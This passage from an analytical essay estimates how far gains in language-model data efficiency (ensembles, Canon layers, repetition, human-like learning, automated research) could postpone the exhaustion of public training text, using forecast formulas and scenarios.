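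Distilling an ensemble into one model doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Training eight 300-million-parameter teachers for 32 passes each, generating their text and training the student takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, more than the five-model ensemble requires. Using one teacher of the same size as the student removes most of the teachers' compute but loses part of the gain.

Even the single 300-million-parameter recipe, scaled up to 15 trillion tokens, would take about 65 times as much compute as the largest existing runs. Developers would have to use far fewer parameters per token than in these experiments, and it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain.

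### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments can also miss real gains. Canon layers, for example, showed no clear benefit on ordinary text until training runs were much longer. Allen-Zhu had first found the benefit in models with under 100 million parameters, using artificial tasks designed to isolate particular skills. A small experiment can therefore be informative if it tests the right skill, even when ordinary benchmarks are too noisy to detect the improvement.

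Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's compute advantage over older networks also grew with scale. A developer who rejected every method without a clear gain in small models would miss improvements like these. The safest approach is to test a method at several sizes, tuning both it and the baseline at each one, and see how the gain changes with size, although that trend may not hold at the next size up.

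### What laboratories have said

In a 2025 discussion of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, team members described a shift from a shortage of compute to a shortage of data. According to a transcription in the web notes *GPT-4.5*, one of them said that, for some aspects of the data, the team was "much more data bound" than with earlier models. The transcription also includes a prediction of a period of "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there". Ten gains of 15 percent would increase data efficiency about fourfold if they multiplied perfectly, but overlap would make the total smaller.

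The team also thought that current methods had limits. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the same discussion, includes remarks that there is a limit to how much insight the transformer can gain from its data and that people learn from far less data.

OpenAI has not published a multiplier for any of its methods, or said how many unique tokens GPT-4.5 trained on or how often it repeated them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* attributes the model's improvement to more compute and data and to better architecture and optimization, but doesn't give the share due to each. In an interview with Big Technology, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the model was about as good as one would predict from its extra compute and efficiency improvements. This suggests that training at that scale still worked as expected, but it doesn't show how much text the efficiency improvements saved.

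Microsoft AI is more open, publishing the token count and average number of passes for each type of source. It warns that the benefits of new methods and datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases". Its researchers test each change on a series of increasingly large models before adopting it, but they report the results as savings in compute or time. Because the tests keep the number of tokens per active parameter fixed, a 1.3-fold saving in compute corresponds to only about a 1.14-fold saving in text. Microsoft does not publish a separate data-efficiency multiplier or a full list of its datasets.

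## How much further could data efficiency improve?

People learn to read, write and do skilled work after taking in a few hundred million words, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens. The comparison is unfair in several ways, but it suggests that models could learn from text much more efficiently. No known method comes close to human efficiency. Some researchers expect AI systems to find one by automating AI research. That may happen, but their argument partly depends on learning methods developed in experiments also working on other tasks, and the evidence for that is mixed.

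### How large is the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

or about 260 million tokens. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens and calls the difference from frontier models close to a millionfold.

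Other estimates of a person's input vary widely. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month for young children. Recordings of 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* picked up an average of 17,267 adult words a day, about half Patel's rate. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, get the same rate as Patel for conversation, but half of those words are the person's own speech. They also calculate input for extreme cases, such as reading 16 hours a day from birth.

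| Assumed input | Words by age 18 | How many times more a model gets from 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 words a month | 22 million | 1.1 million |
| Adult speech recorded near two-year-olds | 113 million | 210,000 |
| 2,000 words an hour | 210 million | 110,000 |
| Constant television | 490 million | 49,000 |
| Constant reading | 1.9 billion | 13,000 |

Each ratio would be about three times smaller with training on 10 trillion tokens, and about three times larger with 100 trillion. The most plausible range is therefore roughly 40,000 to 700,000, and a millionfold gap is possible but high. Frank (2023) similarly puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*.

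### People and models don't learn the same things

People never reach the same loss as language models, so these ratios are not data-efficiency multipliers. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people predicted the next token less accurately than even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. This also weakens Patel's argument that people must be on a different scaling curve, because the roughly eightfold limit on replacing text with parameters applies to models that reach the same loss. People acquire their abilities without reaching that loss.

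The gap has largely closed on grammar. A 410-million-parameter model in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored 80.5 percent on BLiMP after about 300 billion tokens. GPT-BERT, the BabyLM winner, scored 86 percent after training on 100 million words, less than 1/2,000 as much text. Meaning and general knowledge seem harder to learn from so little text. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of individual children's experiences improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but they lagged in meaning and world knowledge behind models trained on artificial text.

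Models also learn about far more subjects than any person. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) points out that nobody could match even a weak 2024 model across the full range of its benchmark questions. Some of the extra text must go towards this breadth, though how much is unclear.

Patel replies that even a trained model needs a great deal of data for each new skill, which breadth can't easily explain. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, and a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would practise it once or twice.

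### Evolution, the senses and earlier experience

Patel argues that evolution could not have given people the equivalent of a model's training, because the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs carrying two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome could still encode a good learning rule, a wiring plan and drives such as curiosity. But if those account for human data efficiency, they fit in less than a gigabyte, which makes it more plausible that researchers could find something similar.

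Experience gives people another advantage. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. People had learned the original game quickly mainly because they already knew what such objects usually do.

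The same essay estimates how much visual data a child receives by age 12. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres carrying 10 bits a second, and the second eye adds about 20 percent more information:

10^6 × 10 × 1.2 × (2 × 10^8 waking seconds) ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 bits

By the essay's estimate, 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child receives 15 times as much information. However, much of what people see is repetitive. Patel counts all sensory experience up to adulthood as only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that count, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would still receive about 100 to 3,000 times as much data as a person.

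Blind people provide better evidence. In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes estimates that vision supplies over 99 percent of sensory data, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as others except where sight is directly relevant. He says the same of deafblind people. So the amount of sensory data probably isn't what makes people efficient learners. Touching objects and acting on the world could still be important, since blind people do both.

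Patel also argues that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is less convincing, because a deaf child with signing parents may see as much language as other children hear.

### Learning within a prompt

Trained models can learn some things from very few examples. A model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, or use a new programming tool after reading the documentation once. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats this as evidence that neural networks learn efficiently once they have good background knowledge, as people do.

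But the model acquired that background knowledge from trillions of tokens, so learning within a prompt does not reduce the text needed to train it. Forethought, a research organisation, notes that such learning is also less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods.

The LessWrong essay concludes that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that developers could close most of the rest by using more compute on familiar methods, such as larger models, replaying past experience, and practising inside a learned simulation of the world. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that no existing general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. This test is fairer than comparing a teenager with an untrained network, and it still leaves a large gap.

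### How might a more human-like learner work?

Children seem to become more efficient as they learn. Frank analysed vocabulary reports for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

t^κ

where t is the child's age. If every month of hearing language counted equally, κ would be 1 and the odds would double when a child's age doubled. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at the lower end, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ stayed around 1.

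Parents reported only the words their children said, so part of the acceleration may reflect better speaking ability. Brain development may also contribute. But children use the words and grammar they know to work out new ones, and a better training method might let models do more of this. The order in which children hear words is a less likely explanation, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level.

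Gwern proposes a much larger change in training. He suspects that current models settle too early on solutions that rely on memorized details. In experiments on "grokking", a small network first memorizes arithmetic problems and only much later finds a general rule. Gwern suggests provoking the same change in a language model with three measures:

1. Use an extremely large model, with 10 to 100 trillion parameters or more.
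2. Train it on about 100 million words of very varied text.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, so that large updates push the model out of solutions based on memorization.

Such a model would probably forget many facts and score poorly for much of its training. Gwern suggests testing the idea first on unusually hard arithmetic problems, to see whether errors fall faster as training grows.

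The compute required is not prohibitive. One pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model over 100 million words takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, so even 1,000 passes would use less compute than the largest existing training runs. Storing and updating that many parameters would probably be harder.

Existing results give little reason to expect a dramatic improvement. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely large models and got a multiplier of only 2.3, and q0, which already uses a cyclical learning rate, gained little over an ordinary ensemble. Those experiments used far fewer parameters per token than Gwern recommends, so his proposal remains untested, but it would need a sharp break from the trend to succeed.

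### What the human example proves

If the comparison with humans holds, it shows that a physical system can acquire general abilities from a few hundred million words plus ordinary experience of the world. The trillions of tokens that developers currently need would then not be a physical requirement. Models might even become more data-efficient than people, since a computer could study each passage for longer than a person can.

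The human example doesn't prove that text alone would be enough to learn this efficiently, or that a modified transformer could do it. Methods in published experiments reduce the data needed by a factor of perhaps two to five, mostly on small datasets. The gap between those savings and human efficiency shows how much room for improvement there may be, but we can't tell from it how quickly methods will improve.

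### Could automated research find the method?

In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argued that AI systems could find a learning algorithm at least as data-efficient as a person. The author has in mind a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant. The argument has four premises:

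1. AI systems can take over AI research before they learn as efficiently as people.
2. They can keep improving AI software without a growing supply of data.
3. A much more efficient learning method exists, and their search will find it.
4. A method developed on tasks inside a data centre will also work on other tasks.

The author concedes that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of research. A reader of the essay argued that progress may not accelerate until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people, because good researchers must learn to judge new methods from few examples.

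Once automation begins, a shortage of text need not stop the experiments, because researchers can reuse the same text each time. A method that learned as well as a person could be demonstrated with only a few hundred million words. Compute is a more serious limit, because the largest past gains in compute efficiency came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes only about a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to all the other changes it counts. If data-efficiency gains follow the same pattern, small experiments will miss most of them. Forethought's author accepts that this dependence on scale could prevent an intelligence explosion from accelerating, but counts it as a shortage of compute rather than data.

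To improve data efficiency further, the author suggests better training algorithms, more learning within a prompt, generated data and entirely new approaches. Success is plausible because people learn language from far less text. Past progress is weak evidence for it, since much of that progress saved compute or came from better text. The author is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's data efficiency.

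The essay also concedes that two problems would slow progress. Current models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of pages about them, and a newly invented method would have no such literature. AI systems would have to write their own or learn from less. Data quality would also become harder to improve once models surpassed the best human examples, because developers could no longer collect better work from experts. The author would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

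### Do better learning methods carry over to new tasks?

Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. The transformer was developed for language and now also processes images and sound. Human learning evolved long before mathematics, yet people can learn string theory.

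These examples show that a learning method can work on new tasks, but not that it will stay data-efficient from one task to the next. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a game-playing algorithm that had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. It beat the human score on 15 of them, but it scored 100 points on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. It did worst in games that require long exploration before any reward.

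Strong weight decay is a similar example in language-model training. It helped when Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch, but not when they trained models further on mathematics.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that evolution tested human learning on a huge variety of real problems. He doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a similar variety, and argues that the data needed for many jobs does not exist. The Forethought paper proposes testing each method on digital tasks that were not used to develop it, along with a few real-world ones.

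Reed's objection is much weaker for learning from text. Researchers can hold out text on many subjects and in many languages, then measure how well a new method predicts it. They can also test the finished model's skills. A method that passed such tests at several dataset sizes would probably help with the rest of the public text, even if it did not help a model run a company or fight a war.

It is much harder to judge how soon automated research might find such a method. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that empirical work on the subject has so far relied on flawed data and models. Most of that work measures how efficiently algorithms use compute, so it is even weaker evidence of how quickly the amount of text they need could fall.

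## By how many years can data-efficiency gains postpone exhaustion?

Demand for training text has grown exponentially, so even a large gain in data efficiency postpones exhaustion only briefly. If the largest datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a method that needs half as much text postpones exhaustion by about ten months. A method that needs a fifth as much postpones it by less than two years, or less than one year if developers use the gain to build better models instead of saving text. On current evidence, the delay is likely to be between a few months and two years, but it could be much longer if demand for text slows.

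### The forecast model

Villalobos and colleagues estimate when the largest training datasets will be as large as the stock of usable public text.

For the stock, they start with 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web and make two adjustments. The first is for quality. They are 95 percent certain that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without a significant loss of performance. The second is for repetition. They take a range of 3 to 15 times from the work of Muennighoff and colleagues, but lower the top of it to 5, because a fifteenfold gain would take far more passes than developers usually make. Multiplying by the geometric midpoints of the two ranges gives

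510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion

which matches the effective stock in the paper. So these 400 trillion tokens represent only about 100 trillion unique ones, each used several times. Epoch AI's summary gives the allowance for repetition as 2 to 5 times. The same calculation then gives about 320 trillion, which may be why the summary puts the stock at 300 trillion.

The demand estimate is the average of two projections, one of which extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95 percent interval: 0.27 to 0.48), which means it multiplied by 10^0.38, or about 2.4, each year.

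The other projection starts from compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

For a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, D is about 410 trillion tokens. This projection stays close to the past trend until around 2030 and then slows, because power, chip production and money limit the growth of compute. With equal weight on each projection, the median year in which a training run uses the whole stock is 2028.

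A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same date. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. Reaching 400 trillion takes growth of 1.43 orders of magnitude, and

1.43/0.38 ≈ 3.8 years

which leads to early 2028.

### Forecasts leave data efficiency out

Villalobos and colleagues discuss data efficiency, but their model has no term for it. They think data efficiency may be improving fast enough to make up for the exhaustion of text, though they don't know the rate. They expect less from selecting better text, because the benefit is probably limited by the share of text that makes a model worse.

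Even so, they conclude that developers will probably overcome the shortage by combining data efficiency, generated text and learning from other kinds of data. Epoch AI's summary adds that developers will put far more resources into these methods once text is scarce relative to compute.

Later forecasts consider more sources of supply and demand, but they don't include a rate of improvement in data efficiency either. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, allowing for images, video, repetition and uncertain quality. In *AI in 2030*, it expects that generated and non-text data will make it possible, though perhaps difficult, to find enough data for the largest training runs.

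*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects much higher demand. It argues that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model may need 240 tokens per active parameter, instead of 20, to make the best use of compute. A training run of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026 would then need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. The essay suggests that developers could repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but doubts this would work well.

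### What a one-time gain is worth

Suppose the largest dataset is D₀ today and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. It reaches the stock S after T years, where

D₀ × 10^(gT) = S

so T = log₁₀(S/D₀)/g. If a new method needs m times less text, the demand in every later year is m times smaller. The stock then lasts until

T = log₁₀(mS/D₀)/g

and the difference between the two dates is

delay = log₁₀(m)/g

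The delay depends on how fast demand grows, but not on the size of the stock or on when the method arrives, provided it arrives before the text runs out. The table includes the 3.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI gives on its page about dataset sizes, and a slower rate.

| Less text needed | Delay if demand grows 2 times a year | 2.4 times a year | 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
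| 2 times | 1.0 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 times | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |

Each further year of delay requires another 2.4-fold gain. Models take in roughly 100,000 times as many words as people do. Even a method that closed this gap would postpone exhaustion by only 13 years if demand somehow kept growing at the same rate.

The formula also works for changes that increase demand. Overtraining by a factor of 100 means using ten times as much text for the same compute, which should bring exhaustion forward by 2.6 years. For that case, Epoch AI projects exhaustion in 2025 instead of 2028.

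The history of the forecast provides another check on the formula. In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It then found that well-filtered web text could replace books and papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold, and that repetition could multiply it by another two to five. The formula predicts that a total gain of 10 to 25 times would postpone exhaustion by 2.6 to 3.7 years, and the forecast moved by four years.

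Paying people to write new text would be an expensive alternative to improving data efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Those words, about 88 trillion tokens, would nearly double the usable unique text and postpone exhaustion by about eight months. A training method with a data-efficiency multiplier of 1.9 would postpone it by the same amount.

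### What a continuing gain is worth

Better methods could also arrive steadily. If the text needed for a given result falls by r orders of magnitude a year, demand grows by only g − r, and the stock lasts

T = log₁₀(S/D₀)/(g − r)

These are the results for growth from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 400 trillion:

| Yearly gain r | Less text needed each year | Years until exhaustion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
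| 0 | No change | 3.8 | 2028 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 5.1 | 2029 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 7.9 | 2032 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 18 | 2042 |
| 0.38 or more | 2.4 times or more | Never | Never |

When the efficiency gain r is close to the growth rate g, a small change in either makes a large difference to the time until exhaustion. With Epoch AI's higher growth rate of 0.57 orders of magnitude a year, a gain of 0.2 only brings that time back to 3.9 years.

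New writing postpones exhaustion in the same way as a small r. Villalobos and colleagues allow for the stock to grow by up to 10 percent a year, or 0.04 orders of magnitude. Growth at that rate would delay exhaustion by only about five months.

The dates in the table assume that the gains began in 2024. If demand has followed the trend since then, it will be about 160 trillion tokens at the start of 2027, only a year before exhaustion. A gain of 0.2 a year beginning then would postpone exhaustion by 1.2 years rather than four.

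### Why the compute rate can't be used

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude each year, but this may not be a suitable value for r because it measures savings in compute rather than data. Setting r at 0.4 would imply that text never runs out, since 0.4 is slightly higher than 0.38.

But that rate, from Ho and colleagues, combines savings in parameters and in text. If each contributed half, r would be 0.2 and text would run out in 2032. Their preferred fit implies an r of about 0.39, but the margin of error includes zero, so the study is consistent both with no delay and with text never running out.

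Other evidence points to a low r. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that it isn't clear whether models have become much more data-efficient in recent years, because developers have mainly given them more and better data. Forethought is much more optimistic about the future but also considers the past rate unclear.

### Less text or a better model?

Everything so far assumes that developers use better methods to train on less text. With a method that has a multiplier of 5, a developer can train a model of the same size to the same loss with a fifth of the text and a fifth of the compute.

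Developers have usually spent such savings on a better model. To see what happens at a fixed compute budget, put the multiplier into the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β

Let D′ = mD be the effective data. Because C = 6ND, we have

6 × N × D′ = m × C

The developer therefore faces the ordinary compute-optimal problem, but with m times the budget. The optimum is still where

αA/N^α = βB/D′^β

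Substituting N = mC/(6D′) shows that the best D′ is proportional to (mC)^(α/(α+β)). The new method therefore raises the effective data by a factor of m^(α/(α+β)). The number of actual tokens is D′/m, so it falls by a factor of

m^(1 − α/(α+β)) = m^(β/(α+β))

The exponent is 0.45 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and 0.51 with the corrected ones, so an efficiency gain of m divides the text needed by roughly the square root of m. A fivefold gain reduces the text needed by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 and postpones exhaustion by 0.8 to 0.9 years, compared with 1.8 years if the text needed fell fivefold. A twofold gain postpones it by about five months.

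The developer makes the model larger by the same factor and, for the fivefold gain, gets a reducible loss about a quarter lower than before. When the text runs out, the model is as good as one trained with the old method on five times the stock. With unlimited text, the old method would have reached that level 1.8 years after the original exhaustion date. The new method therefore allows 1.8 years' worth of extra progress before the text runs out, but developers make that progress in less than a year.

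The same adjustment applies to continuing gains. If compute keeps growing as forecast, a data-efficiency gain of r orders of magnitude a year reduces the annual growth in demand for text by only about half of r. For text never to run out, data efficiency would have to improve by at least 0.74 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 5.5. Even if the whole rate of compute-efficiency gains, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, came from better data efficiency, text would last about eight years from 2024.

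Fixed compute is the better assumption for a forecast, since developers have kept increasing their compute budgets rather than using less compute to reach the same loss. Developers who overtrain are harder to predict, because they might use a data-efficient method to improve a small model with the same text, which would not reduce demand for text.

### Gains already in the forecast

The estimate of the stock already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by 3.7, the value of four passes relative to one, would count repetition twice and overstate the delay by 1.5 years.

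The estimate of the stock also accounts for filtering. If large models can use more of the text that filters now discard, keeping 40 percent of the text instead of 20 would double the stock and postpone exhaustion by about ten months. But a forecast that includes this delay can't also include a benefit from stricter filtering.

The growth rate may involve a third kind of double counting. Developers were already improving their methods between 2010 and 2024, and the trend of 0.38 describes how much text they used as they did so. If those improvements reduced demand for text, the trend already includes the reduction, and only gains faster than those of the past should count towards r.

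### Gains that overlap or cost too much compute

The best multipliers from separate experiments are 1.4 for Canon layers, about 1.2 for a better optimizer, 1.2 for a better order of text, 3.75 for an ensemble and 1.8 for rewriting. If the gains did not overlap, they would multiply to about 14 and delay exhaustion by three years. If they overlap as much as Gundlach and colleagues found that compute savings do, the combined multiplier would be about 6 and the delay two years. Even that estimate is too high, because most of these multipliers come from small models and the one for rewriting includes knowledge from outside the corpus.

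Some methods also take too much compute to be worth using before text runs out. The five-model ensemble of Kim and colleagues took about 47 times as much compute as the standard recipe. With plentiful text, a developer could get roughly the same loss from the standard recipe by using 3.75 times as much text and a model 3.75 times as large, which would take about 14 times the compute. Ensembling therefore makes sense only once there is no more text to add, so it can improve models after exhaustion but can't postpone it.

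Canon layers take hardly any extra compute, so a developer might use them at any point. A single model with strong regularization took nearly five times the compute to reach a data-efficiency multiplier of 2.1, about as much as training a larger model on 2.1 times the data would have taken.

Models could keep improving after text runs out, even without a new method. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers could train larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens and get up to the equivalent of another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, those gains would last a little over three years at most, and the larger models would be expensive to run.

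### Three scenarios

The scenarios below share these assumptions:

- The effective stock stays at 400 trillion tokens.
- Without new gains, demand follows the trend from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. It reaches about 160 trillion at the start of 2027 and 400 trillion in January 2028.
- One-time gains take effect at the start of 2027, and continuing gains begin then.
- All gains come on top of any improvement already in the trend, and none takes extra compute.

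If compute follows the forecast, the number of years from the start of 2027 until exhaustion is

(0.40 + 0.51 × log₁₀ m)/(0.38 − 0.51 × r)

where 0.40 is the remaining distance to the stock in orders of magnitude, and 0.51 is the exponent for fixed compute. If developers use the whole gain to save text, 1 replaces 0.51 in both places.

| Scenario | One-time gain m | Yearly gain r | Delay if compute follows the forecast | Delay if the whole gain saves text |
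|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 0 | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| Middle | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| High | 5 | 0.2 | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |

In the **low** case, only the gain from Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu measured on a trillion tokens, carries over to the largest models. Data efficiency otherwise improves no faster than before.

In the **middle** scenario, Canon layers, a better optimizer and a better order of text together improve data efficiency by a factor of 2. Assuming that their gains don't overlap is optimistic, but the estimate leaves out any benefit from stronger regularization. The continuing gain of 0.05 a year amounts to a factor of 2 over six years, about what improvements to public model recipes seem to have achieved between 2019 and 2025. Some of that progress may already be in the trend, so this scenario assumes that developers roughly double the past rate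 once text becomes scarce.

The **high** case assumes that the fivefold gain Kim and colleagues extrapolated from small datasets holds for 100 trillion unique tokens, and that someone finds a way to get it without the extra compute an ensemble requires. It also assumes that data efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, the highest rate that the NanoGPT speedrun suggests for a small model. There is no direct evidence that either is possible at this scale. The best argument for such a rate is Forethought's claim that AI systems may soon take over much of the research.

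The middle scenario seems the most likely of the three. Its delay of about six months is small compared with the uncertainty about the stock of public text. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the stock spans a factor of ten, which alone makes a difference of 2.6 years in the exhaustion date.

### If demand grows more slowly

The starting point is uncertain too, partly because the largest developers rarely publish how many tokens they train on. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, exactly 2.4 times Llama 3's figure a year earlier. But Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on only 30 trillion tokens in 2026, when the trend would suggest about 100 trillion. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would put demand far ahead of the trend, but no other model in its table has more than 36 trillion.

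If the largest dataset has 40 trillion tokens at the start of 2027 and demand then grows 2.4-fold a year, public text will run out in the second half of 2029 without new efficiency gains. If compute follows the forecast, the gains in the three scenarios postpone this by 0.2, 0.6 and 2.3 years.

Slower growth in compute would matter more. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers are spending more. It projects that spending will stop rising by about 2029 unless AI is a huge commercial success, and that compute would then grow only about 1.4-fold a year. The amount of text needed for compute-optimal training grows with roughly the square root of compute, so demand for text would rise by only about 18 percent a year. At that rate, a fivefold saving in text would last nearly ten years instead of 1.8.

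Developers on the original trend would run out of text in 2028 in the low and middle scenarios, so this slowdown would come too late to help. If they instead start 2027 at 40 trillion tokens and demand slows at the end of 2028, text lasts until 2032 without new gains and until about 2038 in the middle scenario.

In the high scenario, text would never run out from either starting point, because data efficiency would keep improving faster than demand grows. But this combination is unlikely. Data efficiency would probably improve that quickly only if AI systems could do much of the research, and such systems would probably attract enough money to keep compute growing.
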